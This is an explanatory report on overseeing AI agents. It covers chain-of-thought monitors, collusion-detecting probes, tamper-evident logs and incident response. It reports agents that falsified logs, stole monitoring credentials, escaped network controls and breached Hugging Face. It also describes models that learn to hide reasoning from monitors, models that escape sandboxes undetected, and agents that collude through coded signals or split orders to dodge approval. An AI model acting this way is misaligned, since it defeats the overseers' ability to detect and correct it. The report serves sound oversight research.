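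The possibility of a common blind spot limits how much a company should be reassured by finding nothing. Suppose it initially thinks there is a 1% chance that a thousand covert copies are running on its systems. If it could rule out a common blind spot, a year without a discovery should lower its estimate to about 0.03%. With a 10% chance of a blind spot, the estimate should fall only to about 0.12%, and no number of years without a discovery would bring it below 0.1%. Finding nothing is still good evidence that no copies are running, but after the first year or so, further years add very little.

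This is a particular concern for AI companies because they often use AI models as monitors. Two instances of one model are likely to miss many of the same things, much as two computers infected with fast16 would make the same error. A monitor built on a different model would probably have different weaknesses, although models trained on similar data may share some.

A different kind of check, one that does not rely on the compromised system, would do more to lower the 10%. The engineers whose simulations failed needed a computer that had never been connected to their network, and the operators at Natanz needed a gauge whose readings did not pass through the infected software. For an AI company, the equivalent might be a record of network traffic kept on equipment that its AI agents cannot access.

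## Can overseers catch covert activity by reading a model's reasoning?

An agent's chain of thought can often show why it sent a file, while a log of network traffic can show only that it did. In *chain-of-thought monitoring*, as *The Answer Is Not the Argument* (2026) defines it, one language model inspects another's reasoning and flags what it finds. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) reports that this can be far more effective than monitoring a model's actions and outputs alone.

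### From transcript to alarm

In the furniture firm, chain-of-thought monitoring might work like this:

1. The firm's software collects each agent's reasoning, its actions and their results.
2. A second model, the monitor, reads this text with instructions on what to look for. OpenAI's monitors look for deception, cheating, data theft, sabotage and attempts to get around security, among other things.
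3. The monitor scores how suspicious the run looks.
4. If the score passes a threshold, the software alerts a person who can stop the agent.

As with a detector of hidden messages, a monitor's usefulness depends on its hit rate, which researchers here call *recall*, and its false-alarm rate. Suppose the firm's agents complete 2,000 runs in a month, and the manager would object to 20 of them. A monitor with a recall of 90% and a false-alarm rate of 2% catches 18 of the 20, but it also flags about 40 innocent runs, so fewer than a third of its 58 alarms are real. She could lower the threshold to catch the other two, but she would then have to investigate more innocent runs.

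Either number is easy to improve at the expense of the other, so researchers often combine them. *Monitorability as a Free Gift* (2026) multiplies recall by the share of innocent runs that the monitor correctly passes, which gives 0.90 × 0.98, or about 0.88, for the manager's monitor. A monitor that flagged everything would score zero despite perfect recall, because it would pass no innocent runs.

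A firm that rents its models may not be able to read their reasoning. According to *Beyond Training* (2026), OpenAI shows customers only summaries of its models' reasoning, while Anthropic has a setting that returns the raw text. Google displays the reasoning in its own console but doesn't pass it to customers' software. A monitor that reads summaries will miss anything suspicious that they leave out.

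### What OpenAI's monitors would have caught

OpenAI did not run its monitors on the hacking tests that led to the break-in, although it already used them on many of its most advanced training runs. The agents posted the first message on the new board about three days before they ran code on Hugging Face's servers. If OpenAI's current system would indeed have paged staff more than a day before the breach, the page would have come within about two days of that message.

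But in the meantime, while reviewing past runs, OpenAI had used what it learned from the investigation to raise the monitor's recall for the kinds of behaviour involved in the incident. The result suggests that the system would catch a similar incident, but a fair test would use misbehaviour that its designers had not studied.

OpenAI's account of the result also gives no false-alarm rate, which matters in a test where agents are supposed to hack. If the company launched 30,000 agents and the monitor wrongly flagged 1% of them, staff would have about 300 false alarms. They had already let a run continue on 27 June after a genuine alert, and they might have done so again if the next genuine alert had arrived among hundreds of false ones.

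OpenAI now requires chain-of-thought monitoring for all reinforcement learning and all tests in which a model uses tools, if the model is at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol. For models in the class of Astra, its next generation, the rule also covers all other work with tools. The rule would have covered July's tests. It does not cover models weaker than GPT-5.6 Sol, although OpenAI says it eventually wants to monitor every workload in which a model has tools.

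### Reasoning that leaves out the reason

A monitor that reads all of a model's reasoning can still miss things, because the reasoning may not mention what drove the answer. In several experiments, researchers put a hint in a question, and the model followed the hint without mentioning it. In 2025, Emmons and colleagues argued that the questions in these earlier experiments were easy enough for the model to answer without reasoning, so the text it wrote only justified the answer afterward. They argued that monitors should be able to follow a model's reasoning on tasks where the model needs it.

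Bürger, Komorowski and colleagues (2026), in *Chain of Thought Monitoring Can Fail Even When CoT Is Necessary*, tested this argument on hard problems such as medical diagnosis. They looked at cases where the model had less than a 1% chance of giving the answer without reasoning first, so it could not have been justifying an answer it already had. They then compared its answers with and without a particular fact about the patient. Suppose the model gives the correct diagnosis 50% of the time when it has the fact and 40% of the time when it does not. The fact must then have influenced at least

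(0.50 − 0.40) / 0.50 = 20%

of its correct answers. If the model mentions the fact's influence in fewer than 20% of them, its reasoning is leaving something out.

On one difficult diagnosis task, the patient's sex influenced at least 19% of the correct answers, and a clinical detail influenced at least 24%. The written reasoning almost never mentioned either influence. Bürger and colleagues explain that a model may need written reasoning for one part of a task and not for another. For example, it might have to convert laboratory results into familiar units step by step, but be able to take the patient's age into account without writing about it. They expect monitoring to become reliable when the behaviour itself requires many consecutive reasoning steps.

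These were small open models doing harmless tasks, so the percentages don't show how often a commercial agent would conceal misconduct. The explanation suggests which kinds of covert activity monitors are likely to miss. Agents planning a break-in over several days have to reason about it at length, but a purchasing agent that signals to a partner by choosing one of several equally good suppliers may hardly need to think about the signal. Its written reasoning might cover only price and delivery, and the order itself would look normal. *Innocent-looking AI reasoning can make bad behavior harder to catch* (Brodsky, 2026) reports research suggesting that monitoring can fail when the reasoning is the main clue that something is wrong.

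### Training the evidence away

Training can also make a model's reasoning less useful to overseers. In 2025, Baker and colleagues found that monitors reliably caught advanced models cheating on coding tasks. But when they penalised models during training whenever a monitor flagged their reasoning, the models learned to write reasoning that evaded it. A model trained this way can keep cheating without writing about it. This is worse than using a monitor that removes only the misbehaviour it detects, because the training changes the model itself.

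Anwar, Bakker and colleagues (2026), in *Monitorability Is Trainable*, produced a model with this problem and then tried to repair it. They trained a small Qwen model to write programs that passed the tests it could see while evading a monitor that read its reasoning. They then used hidden tests to identify the programs that cheated. The monitor flagged only 1.4% of the cheating programs, about half the rate at which it flagged honest ones (2.9%).

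To repair the model, they rewarded it for reasoning that made its answer easier to predict. The model attempted each problem several times, and apart from an adjustment for the answer's length, the reward for each attempt was

ln[P(answer | its own reasoning) / average P(answer | reasoning from each attempt)].

If the reasoning has nothing to do with the answer, the answer is equally likely after any reasoning, and the reward is zero. But suppose there are four attempts, and an answer has a probability of 80% after its own reasoning and 20% after the reasoning from each of the other three. The average is 35%, so the reward is ln(0.80/0.35), or about 0.83.

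A model could also earn this reward by inventing a private code in which harmless phrases stand for particular ways of cheating. The researchers therefore added a penalty for changing which answers follow from a given piece of reasoning. The table applies their results to 1,000 programs, assuming 100 are cheats.

| Repair | Recall | False-alarm rate | Cheats caught (of 100) | False alarms (of 900) |
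|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.4% | 2.9% | 1 | 26 |
| Reward only | 54.5% | 20.1% | 55 | 181 |
| Reward and penalty | 37.4% | 3.9% | 37 | 35 |

With the penalty, about half of the alarms are genuine, compared with fewer than a quarter without it. The monitor still misses 63 of the 100 cheats, so a developer should not assume that it can train against a monitor and undo the damage later. Longer reasoning alone doesn't explain the improvement, because the monitor caught only 3.9% of the cheats by a model rewarded just for reasoning at greater length.

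Developers can cause a milder version of the problem by training models to keep their reasoning short, which saves money. When Anwar and colleagues did this to a larger model, its reasoning became less complete and harder to follow. On difficult science questions, its score fell from 3.79 to 3.48 out of 4. Their repair recovered 56% of that loss and kept 80% of the savings.

Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025) had warned in *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, a position paper by researchers from across the field, that this kind of oversight might be fragile. They called it promising but imperfect, and urged developers to consider how their decisions would affect it. An issue brief from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, gives the example of a developer that turns down a small gain in capability because it would make the model's reasoning much harder to read. It also notes that safety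 considerations can conflict. Scoring a model's individual reasoning steps might make the model safer, but it may mean training on the text that monitors rely on.

### Are newer models harder to read?

Early in 2026, the evidence was fairly reassuring. In March, OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that's good* reported that models were bad at shaping their own reasoning on request. According to The Decoder, GPT-5.4 Thinking succeeded only 0.3% of the time when its reasoning was 10,000 characters long. A model that can't control its reasoning will have trouble keeping a plan out of it.

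In May, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) published *Loss of Oversight* (Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues), a study of how oversight might deteriorate, based partly on 25 expert interviews. Taylor's personal view was that oversight was "not great, not terrible", because AI systems that deliberately misbehave "can usually be caught". Taylor also thought that oversight might be unusually easy at the moment.

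AISI's next report, on 2 December, was more worrying. In *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) found that many of the properties that let monitors catch misbehaviour were weakening, some faster than the institute had expected. The figures below come from an account on the Chinese news site 凤凰网, *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026).

OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved, without writing out any working, maths problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes. Earlier models had reached about 6 minutes at best. METR was reassured in May because models needed to reason in writing on hard tasks. This finding weakens that reassurance. A 40-minute maths problem is still much easier than the attack on Hugging Face, which occupied hundreds of agents for days, but splitting an order for hinges to avoid the manager's approval would take a person far less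 than 40 minutes.

Newer models were also better at leaving specified content out of their reasoning when the researchers told them to, though they struggled to do this over tens of thousands of words. AISI has no figures for how often models leave content out in ordinary use.

If reasoning becomes less informative, overseers will have to rely more on what agents do. AISI therefore tested a monitor that saw only actions. The test included a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 with its safeguards turned off. In the least protected of the simulated sandboxes, it escaped undetected in 45% of its attempts, compared with less than 15% for earlier models. It refused to try in 64% of the runs, so it escaped undetected in about 16% of all runs (0.36 × 0.45). The monitor caught nearly all the escapes that required the most complicated actions, so elaborate misbehaviour again seems to be the hardest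 kind to hide.

Developers have reported similar changes in their own models. OpenAI found a "substantial decrease" in Astra's monitorability compared with earlier models, according to The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model*. Google DeepMind also acknowledged that Gemini 4 Argon was less monitorable than its predecessors, according to 凤凰网.

Ordinary progress may make models harder to monitor. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) found that models reason better without writing when their initial training makes them better at predicting text. Some design changes have the same effect. Reinforcement learning and training on text from other models can give a model more control over its written reasoning. OpenAI expects monitoring to become harder as models become more intelligent.

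However, OpenAI acknowledges that these abilities are imperfect guides to monitorability. *The First Few Tokens Matter* (2026) compared 12 models and found that the relationship between control over reasoning and monitorability depended on the tasks used to measure them. A model may also be able to hide its reasoning but have no motive to do so.

Knowing that it is being monitored may give a model a reason to reveal less of its reasoning. OpenAI found that agents wrote noticeably less reasoning when told that a monitor was reading it. Yet when OpenAI's agents tried to tamper with their own records and weaken the company's internal monitoring, their reasoning remained transparent. METR found no evidence that any agent had successfully falsified its reasoning. AISI still considers monitoring useful, especially for misbehaviour that is hard to disguise or takes a lot of reasoning, but sees no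 sign that the decline in monitorability will reverse by itself.

### More text than anyone can read

Transparent reasoning doesn't help if there is too much of it to read. The outside investigators of the Hugging Face incident had six days at OpenAI's offices and about 1,300 transcripts, many of them millions of tokens long. A *token* is a piece of text, on average about three-quarters of an English word. At 250 words a minute, a person would need 50 hours to read a million tokens. Even if every transcript were only that long, reading them all would take 65,000 hours, or more than 30 years of full-time work.

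The investigators gave most of the reading to AI agents, which used about $400,000 in model credits, or roughly $300 per transcript. At that rate, examining 30,000 agents would cost about $9 million. A routine monitor should be much cheaper per transcript, because the investigators reread the same material many times to answer new questions. But a company has to pay for monitoring on every run, including the great majority in which nothing is wrong.

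The AI analysts also wrote well over a thousand pages for the investigators to read, much of it hard to understand, and often failed to highlight the most important findings. Wijk and colleagues call the analysts "often-unreliable" but admit that they had to defer to them a good deal. The analysts made errors that the investigators didn't notice for some time. Wijk and colleagues believe that a reasonable human researcher, given similar instructions and enough time, would have avoided most of these errors. Better instructions helped somewhat. Even with these problems, the investigators could not have done a similar study in the time they had without AI.

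### When the reader is also an AI

An overseer who relies on an AI monitor has to worry about both the monitor's honesty and the agent's, as the outside investigators did with GPT-5.6 Sol.

One remedy is to test the monitor on cases where the overseer already knows the answer. If a company slips in 50 transcripts that contain known misconduct and the monitor flags 40, its recall for that kind of misconduct is about 80%. This works whether the monitor is careless or dishonest, as long as it can't recognise the planted transcripts. That may be hard to ensure. In 96% of runs in one of AISI's pre-release evaluations, Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being tested. The test also reveals little about how well the monitor catches kinds of misconduct that the overseer didn't think to include.

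A company can also compare two monitors to estimate how many cases both missed. Suppose one finds 60 genuine cases of misconduct and the other finds 50, with 30 cases in common. The second monitor found half of the first one's cases, so if the two work independently, it probably finds about half of all cases. Its 50 cases therefore imply a total of about 100. Together the monitors found 80, so about 20 remain undiscovered.

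This estimate can be badly wrong if the monitors are copies of one model with the same blind spots. They might then have 45 cases in common, and the same calculation would give a total of about 67. Since the monitors found 65, the company would conclude that it had missed only two cases, when it might still have missed 35.

People therefore still need to read some of the text, including text that the monitors have passed. They can read short extracts instead of whole transcripts. A 2,000-word extract takes about eight minutes, so one person could read 300 in a 40-hour week. If the extracts are chosen at random and none contains misconduct, the reader can be about 95% confident that fewer than 1% of all such extracts do. This sampling is useful for detecting an agent that often writes about cheating, but it would almost certainly miss a single sentence about it in a transcript of several million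 words.

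## Can a monitor recognise a group of AI systems colluding?

Suppose the furniture firm now has three purchasing agents, and each orders €4,000 worth of hinges on the same day. A monitor that reads their transcripts one at a time finds three permitted orders. Only a monitor that compares the transcripts will notice that the orders add up to a €12,000 purchase that nobody approved.

*Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* (2026) points out that when agents split a harmful task between them, the harm may be visible only in their combined records. A company can address this by merging the records in chronological order, but only for the agents it controls.

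Merged records may still not be enough to reveal collusion. In one test scenario from the University of Oxford, two AI stock analysts secretly agree to promote the same share. One praises it and the other criticises its rivals. Both arguments are defensible, so someone reading them together might see only two analysts who happened to agree. *Who Else Is In?* finds a similar problem at the recruiting stage, where wording that lets two agents recognise a shared intent may be too vague to justify a monitor's intervention.

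### Reading the models instead of their messages

The Oxford researchers therefore looked inside the models. A model's *activations* are the numbers it computes internally as it processes text, and a *probe* is a simple classifier that learns to recognise a pattern in them. Rose, Abdelnabi and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting Multi-Agent Collusion Through Multi-Agent Interpretability*, trained probes on the activations of agents that they had told to collude and of honest agents in the same discussions. Training finds a direction, **d**, that separates the two kinds. If **z** is an agent's activations, its score is

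s = **z** · **d**,

and a higher score means that the agent looks more like the colluders in the training data.

The overseer wants a verdict on the whole group, without knowing which members to suspect. Say that four agents score 2.4, 1.8, 0.3 and −0.1. Rose and colleagues tried five ways of combining such readings:

- *Peak Suspicion* takes the highest score, 2.4.
- *Deception Split* subtracts the average of the two lowest scores from the average of the two highest, which gives 2.1 − 0.1 = 2.0.
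- *Asymmetry Probe* feeds the scores' average, range and variance, together with the Deception Split, into a second classifier.
- *Sorted Concatenation* ranks the agents by score and gives a classifier their activations in that order.
- *Activation Alignment* ignores the scores and measures how similar the agents' activations are, averaged over every pair.

Peak Suspicion suits a group in which one colluder stands out, while Deception Split can detect a pair of colluders who each look only mildly suspicious. Rose and colleagues know of no test that is best against every possible colluding group, and none of their five tests was best in every case.

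### Committees, pipelines and a blackjack table

They trained the probes on simulated committees of four agents, using 50 scenarios from fields such as medicine, hiring and insurance. In the colluding runs, two members had a private channel for planning and secret instructions to push one of two options. They then applied the probes, without retraining, to two kinds of test that looked quite different.

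The first consisted of six kinds of teamwork, including code review, stock analysis and news writing. The second was a blackjack game in which one agent kept track of the cards and told a partner when to bet heavily, using a code hidden in ordinary table talk. Each pair invented its own code before the game.

Rose and colleagues report most results as *AUROC*, the probability that a randomly chosen colluding run scores higher than a randomly chosen honest one. It ranges from 0.5 for guessing to 1 for perfect separation. On the committees, all four models tested reached 1.00 with the best techniques. The table shows the averages over all five techniques on the other tests.

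| Model | Blackjack | Six kinds of teamwork |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | 1.00 | 0.87 |
| Qwen3 32B | 1.00 | 0.78 |
| DeepSeek-R1 32B | 0.92 | 0.75 |
| gpt-oss-20b | 0.71 | 0.64 |

The blackjack figure was at least 0.99 with the best technique for each model, even though the probes' training data contained no card games or hidden codes.

A monitor that reads the table talk compares better with the probes when it is told what kind of collusion to look for. In Oxford Engineering's *How can we tell when AI agents are secretly colluding?*, project co-lead Carissa Cullen says that Claude Sonnet 5 marked every run as collusion when the researchers asked it to look for suspicious behaviour. When they described the card-counting threat, it caught 19 of the 20 colluding games and wrongly flagged 9 of the 20 honest ones. When they also showed it examples of such games, it made no mistakes. With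 examples from the committees, which were closest to what the probes had learned from, it caught 11 of the colluding games and raised no false alarms. The probes' main advantage was that the researchers didn't have to specify what kind of collusion to expect.

Outside blackjack, the probes would work poorly as an alarm. On the six kinds of teamwork, the best technique on Llama caught 38% of colluding runs at a false-alarm rate of 1%. The false-alarm rate is uncertain because there were at most 36 honest runs to test against. With so few runs, meeting a 1% limit means raising no false alarms at all, and a monitor with a true false-alarm rate of 8% would do that about one time in 20.

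Colluders were also harder to detect in larger groups. In tests by Rose and colleagues, Deception Split's score on the teamwork tasks for Qwen3 fell from 0.88 with two colluders among four agents to 0.58 with two among eight. By comparison, about 1,200 agents used the message board in the Hugging Face incident.

Those agents had not been told to collude, whereas the Oxford colluders had. Rose and colleagues tested the probes on agents without such an instruction, using a set-up from Shi and colleagues in which two agents approve each other's work although a software fault prevents them from checking it properly. Three of the five techniques did no better than chance, and the best reached 0.73. The researchers acknowledge that the agents may have judged badly rather than colluded.

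### Told to collude, or deciding to?

A probe trained on agents that were told to collude might learn to recognise only the instruction. In *What Do Collusion Probes Read?* (November 2026), Mohsin and Rahman tested for this by adding groups that resemble colluders but do not collude.

Their committees had between three and eight agents, all running on the Qwen3-14B model, which discussed a case for four rounds and then voted between two options. The evidence supported one option. In 1,000 runs, a hidden subset of agents received instructions to push the other, and in 412 of these every colluder voted for it. The 1,900 comparison runs included ordinary committees and four kinds of look-alike:

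- agents that used a private channel to coordinate honestly;
- agents that received the instruction to collude and refused;
- agents that openly stated a preference for the weaker option;
- committees whose chair openly cited costs in favour of that option.

Mohsin and Rahman identify three pitfalls in earlier tests. The first is scoring a run after the vote. If a run counts as collusion only when the colluders vote for their target, a monitor can succeed by reading the votes. A rule that flagged any committee with a vote for the target reached an AUROC of 0.99 after the vote but caught nothing before it. For two language models that read the discussion, the AUROC fell from 0.97 after the vote to 0.67 before it.

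Mohsin and Rahman write that Rose and colleagues at Oxford scored their committees after the vote. The Oxford paper is inconsistent on this point: one appendix describes readings taken from the three rounds of discussion, and another describes readings taken from the final recommendation. But the team did discard every committee in which the two colluders failed to vote for their target, so their test gives little evidence about detecting failed attempts, which an overseer would also want to catch.

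The second and most damaging pitfall is that a detector may pick up the instruction to collude rather than the collusion itself. A probe built by the Oxford method could not distinguish colluders from agents that had received the same instruction and refused it; it scored 0.46, roughly chance. Mohsin and Rahman also rebuilt AcMAS, a detector that flags agents whose activations differ from those of normal agents. It flagged 88% of colluders and 85% of refusers.

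They then trained a stronger probe whose innocent examples included refusers. It caught 86% of attempts at a 1% false-alarm rate and separated colluders from refusers perfectly. But the refusers' prompts contained an extra note saying that they had declined, so the probe could have been detecting the note. When the researchers removed the instruction and the private messages from the text the model processed, the probe's score fell from 1.00 to 0.61.

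| Detector and comparison | Easier test | Stricter test |
|---|---|---|
| Language models reading the discussion | 0.97 after the vote | 0.67 before the vote |
| Rebuilt AcMAS, colluders against others | 0.93 against ordinary agents | 0.57 against refusers |
| Stronger probe, colluders against refusers | 1.00 with the instruction | 0.61 without it |

The last drop in the score may overstate the problem, because a probe can do badly on text unlike its training data. With two other models and on a code-review task, the score fell only to between 0.75 and 0.80. However, the probe also flagged 59% of the runs in which agents received the instruction but neither made a private deal nor voted for the target, which supports the main result.

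The third pitfall concerns the comparison with monitors that read text. In 57% of the attempts, no colluder argued for the target in public before the vote, so a text monitor had little to find. The best monitor Mohsin and Rahman could build from the agents' public positions caught 5% of attempts at a 1% false-alarm rate. The stronger probe caught 86%, but much of its lead came from the secret instruction, which affected the activations and never appeared in the discussion. The gap therefore doesn't show that text monitors read badly.

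### What is left when the instruction is gone

Mohsin and Rahman also tested whether a probe could detect an agent's decision to collude. They gave agents identical instructions, told them they could choose whether to collude, and trained the probe to separate those that joined from those that refused. Because the instructions were identical, the probe could not rely on differences between prompts. It scored 0.98 on new scenarios, and still scored 0.73 at separating colluders from refusers after the researchers removed the instruction.

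So the decision leaves a trace, but an alarm based on it is weak. At a 1% false-alarm rate, the best version of this probe caught 45% of attempts, and its worst false alarms came from agents coordinating honestly in private. Adding more examples of agents joining did not help.

In a further test, the researchers trained the collusive goal into some agents' weights, so that no prompt mentioned it. The stronger probe separated these agents from honestly trained ones almost perfectly (0.995). But at its original alarm threshold, it flagged 21% of the groups with honestly trained agents. The decision probe raised no false alarms but caught only 14% of the colluding groups.

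Mohsin and Rahman conclude that probes mostly detect an agent that holds a collusive goal and has not refused it, wherever the goal came from. This is their interpretation, and the probe may instead have picked up some other trace left by the training. If they are right, a probe could still be very useful when the overseer can't see the instruction. For example, a dishonest supplier might hide an instruction to the furniture firm's agents in an invoice, and a probe might reveal that the agents had adopted it.

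We don't know whether a probe would reveal collusion that agents arrive at by themselves. On recordings that Shi and colleagues released, Mohsin and Rahman's probe did no better than chance, while a simple word-counting program scored 0.89 because the agents discussed the collusion openly. Rose and colleagues had found open discussion in only 2 of 229 cases, but they generated their own runs and searched only the agents' justifications and later reflections.

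### One genuine alarm in 106

Even a much better monitor would have trouble if collusion is rare. Imagine that 1 group in 10,000 colludes, and that a monitor catches 95% of colluding groups and wrongly flags 1% of honest ones. Among a million groups, 100 collude and the monitor catches 95 of them. It also flags 9,999 of the 999,900 honest groups. The chance that an alarm is genuine is

95 / (95 + 9,999) ≈ 1/106.

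An overseer who shut down every flagged group would stop about 105 honest groups for each colluding one.

A second check can help a great deal, because each group flagged by the first has a 1 in 106 chance of colluding instead of 1 in 10,000. If the second check is as accurate as the first and makes its mistakes independently, it would confirm about 90 of the 95 genuine alarms and only 100 of the 9,999 false ones.

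| Checks that must all raise an alarm | Colluding groups caught (of 100) | Honest groups flagged (of 999,900) | Alarms that are genuine |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | 95 | 9,999 | 0.9% |
| Two, independent | 90 | 100 | 47% |
| Three, independent | 86 | 1 | 99% |

Each check lets a few more colluding groups through, but the second has to examine only about 10,000 of the million groups, so it can be slower and more expensive than the first.

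It is difficult to find two checks whose errors are independent. The Oxford-style probe and the rebuilt AcMAS work in different ways, yet neither could distinguish agents that refused to collude from agents that colluded. If 1,000 of the honest groups contained an agent that had refused an instruction to collude, and both checks flagged the same 850 of them, the second check would remove none of those false alarms, and only about one in 11 of the remaining alarms would be genuine. Following a probe with a search of payment records would probably work better than using two probes, because an agent that refused to split an order leaves no split order in the records. Reading the agents' chains of thought could provide another check.

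An overseer can also keep watching the same group. If each round of discussion produced readings three times as likely from colluders as from honest agents, the odds of collusion would triple every round. Nine rounds would multiply the odds by 3⁹, or 19,683, so odds that started at 1 to 9,999 would reach about 2 to 1. Rose and colleagues set out a method of this kind but leave testing it to future work. This method also needs fresh evidence each round, but a probe that wrongly flags a refusal as collusion in the first round will probably do so again in later rounds.

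The results are worse at the accuracy researchers have measured. The decision probe detects 45% of colluding groups at a 1% false-alarm rate, so only one alarm in 223 would be genuine. A stricter threshold, with a 0.1% false-alarm rate, would raise this to one in 43, but the probe would then miss 76% of colluding groups.

### What the methods need

An alarm threshold chosen in one setting may not suit another. When Mohsin and Rahman moved their stronger probe between committees and code review, its false-alarm rate rose from the intended 1% to 2.5% in one direction and 4% in the other. At a 4% false-alarm rate, only one in 422 of the 95% monitor's alarms would be genuine. The overseer therefore needs many honest runs from each new task to reset the threshold, but no examples of collusion.

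The overseer also has to know which agents to consider together. Four agents can form 11 groups of two or more, and 30 agents can form more than a billion. Mohsin and Rahman's method for identifying the colluders doesn't have to test every group, because the most suspicious group of any given size consists of the agents with the highest scores. The method identified the colluders exactly without being given their number, but it did so mostly by detecting which agents had received the instruction. Mohsin and Rahman tested it on no more than eight agents.

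A probe may also catch less collusion when agents know about it. When Mohsin and Rahman warned their agents that a monitor was reading their internal activity, the stronger probe caught 71% of collusion attempts, down from 87%. When they also told the colluding agents to evade the monitor, it caught 55%. Resetting the probe's threshold recovered much of the loss. They did not test agents trained to evade a probe.

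Above all, someone must be able to read the activations of every agent in the group. Oxford Engineering points out that developers can do this for their own models, as can anyone running a model with public weights. The furniture firm can't if it rents a closed model, so it would need the developer to run the probe and pass on any alarms. If its purchasing agents came from one developer and its bookkeeping agent from another, neither developer could read every agent's activations.

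Sharing activations between developers would not fully solve this, because different models represent information differently. When Rose and colleagues applied a probe trained on Qwen3 to a larger OpenAI model, they had to discard part of the data because Qwen3's activations had 5,120 numbers and the OpenAI model's had 2,880. They call the results exploratory.

Outsiders are the least able to recognise collusion. The volunteers who traced suspected AI agents across public websites in September had only the agents' posts to work from and could not have run a probe on the agents themselves.

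## What records, access limits and reporting rules does monitoring need?

A monitor can check only the records it receives, and its alarms are useful only if someone can act on them. By 19 July, OpenAI's agents had been able to write files to the shared package service for three months, and that day they read credentials for the company's security monitoring tool. Both problems came from the agents' access, so a better monitor would not have solved either one.

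### Logs that agents cannot reach

An agent can corrupt a log by changing an old entry or by making a new one false from the start. A *hash chain* exposes changes to old entries. It relies on a hash function, H, which turns any text into a short fingerprint that changes if even one letter does. Each fingerprint also depends on the one before it:

fingerprint *n* = H(fingerprint *n* − 1, entry *n*).

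Suppose the furniture manager copies the latest fingerprint to her own computer every evening. If the purchasing agent later deletes Tuesday's request to split the order, it has to recalculate every fingerprint since Tuesday, and the last one will no longer match her copy.

A hash chain would have done little against the July tampering that Wijk and colleagues found, because the agents falsified new entries, which the chain would have preserved as written. However, the agents had to prepare the falsification, and the transcript recorded them doing so. If software immediately copies each entry to another machine, an agent can't later remove that evidence.

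Overseers need a second record from another source to catch an entry that was false from the start. Such a record helped solve the case on 20 July. According to OpenAI, Hugging Face reported that its own investigation had found the address of OpenAI's package service and an outside storage account that the agents had used. To hide the connection, agents would have had to alter both companies' records.

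OpenAI's transcripts also lacked times for individual actions, giving only approximate times for the start and end of each run. OpenAI told the investigators that it could not reconstruct the missing times with the time and computing power available, so the investigators estimated them and checked their method against exact times for 20 actions. A company that wants to merge several agents' records to see whether they split a task needs to record the time of each action as it happens.

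### Separate logins and fewer shared services

If both of the furniture firm's agents log in to the shared folder as "office", the log shows only that "office" left a request there. OpenAI's agents shared a login in much the same way. With separate logins, the package service's log could have shown which agent left each note, and staff could have cut off individual agents. The outside investigators were at first unsure whether a name on the board always referred to the same agent, and they became confident only after OpenAI gave them a much larger set of transcripts.

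Separate logins would not have stopped the agents from communicating. OpenAI withdrew the shared login from new research work on 5 and 6 July, and agents had a new board by 8 July. Agents needed no more access to post there than to install software.

Keeping agents apart means reducing what they share. If 30,000 agents use one service, about 450 million pairs of agents could exchange notes through it. If the company gives each group of 100 its own copy, only about 1.5 million pairs can. If, as assumed before, one agent in 10,000 would start a message board, the company should still expect about three boards, but each could reach at most 99 other agents, whereas about 1,200 used the main board in July. Putting agents with the same task in different groups would also help, because in July such agents sought one another out and formed teams.

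OpenAI went further and removed the package service from that research environment. The drawback is that the service was meant to give agents the software they needed without direct internet access. Splitting up internal services also doesn't stop agents from communicating through public ones, such as the German wiki where agents traded test answers.

### Safeguards that do not fail together

The package service was also part of the barrier between the agents and the internet. On 9 July, OpenAI's network controls blocked an agent from connecting directly, so it got out through the package service. An agent that defeated the supervised downloads did not have to defeat the network controls, so counting the two as separate safeguards would have overstated the protection.

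OpenAI concludes that each security goal needs several overlapping controls that work independently. For high-risk work, it now limits network access both at the sandbox and across the surrounding cluster of computers. If agents could defeat each layer one time in ten, they would defeat both one time in a hundred, provided the layers were independent. But if one administrator account can change both layers, agents that steal it defeat both at once. On 19 July, agents used stolen credentials to create connections that may have exposed some of OpenAI's internal systems to the internet. OpenAI is therefore adding controls to stop agents from changing their own network limits.

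Safeguards that start out independent may not stay that way. OpenAI notes that several seemingly unrelated changes, made over days or weeks, can combine to open a gap. It plans to have its own models attack its defences regularly to find such gaps first.

### Thirty minutes to show that an alarm is false

The responders who let the test continue on 27 June did not have to prove that it was harmless. OpenAI's most severe alerts, such as those for a breach of a critical security boundary, now page staff at any hour, and OpenAI expects staff to pause the activity unless they can conclusively show within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. OpenAI also aims to notify staff within 30 minutes of detecting something worrying, so up to an hour could pass between detection and a pause.

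That is much faster than the five and a half hours OpenAI took on 19 July, but agents can do a lot in an hour. They posted about 400 messages an hour in the main board's first three hours. OpenAI is working on software that would end a test automatically if the people it pages don't respond quickly.

Staff who are paged may end the experiment themselves. When OpenAI published its technical report, it had not yet specified who makes the other decisions, including who can approve a restart. Approving a restart matters as much as deciding to stop. OpenAI resumed its tests on 7 July, and the new board appeared the next day. The person who approves a restart should probably not be someone whose experiment is waiting for it.

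Staff also need to know what is running before they can stop it. By 23 July, OpenAI's staff had reported shutting down all work using the research model's family. Six days later, they shut down another version that they had since found in light use.

Under the 30-minute rule, false alarms take up a lot of staff time. If each severe alert occupies three people for half an hour, 100 alerts a day will take 150 hours, or a full working day for about 19 people. A commenter on the LessWrong copy of the report by Wijk and colleagues expects one employee to be responsible for alerts from hundreds or even thousands of agents. That employee would see summaries written by other models, which might describe the agents too favourably, and half an hour may not be long enough to discover what a summary left out.

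Pauses also cost money, but they may be worth it. Suppose a pause costs $20,000 in idle computers and delayed work, and would prevent $10 million of damage if the alarm is genuine. Pausing then makes sense whenever the chance that the alarm is genuine exceeds 0.2%. It would be justified even for the collusion monitor, with one genuine alarm in 106 (about 0.9%). But the rule does not protect against staff who, after pausing 105 harmless runs for each harmful one, will be tempted to declare the next alarm false without checking it properly.

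### Warning before there is proof

Intelligence agencies decide in advance which signs of a possible attack to watch for, because proof may not come until the attack itself. The Institute for Security and Technology's *AI Loss of Control Risk* applies this method to loss of control, in which an AI system strays beyond its authorised limits until its operators can no longer prevent, contain or reverse the results. It calls a behaviour that could signal loss of control an *indicator*, and documented evidence that the behaviour is occurring an *indication*.

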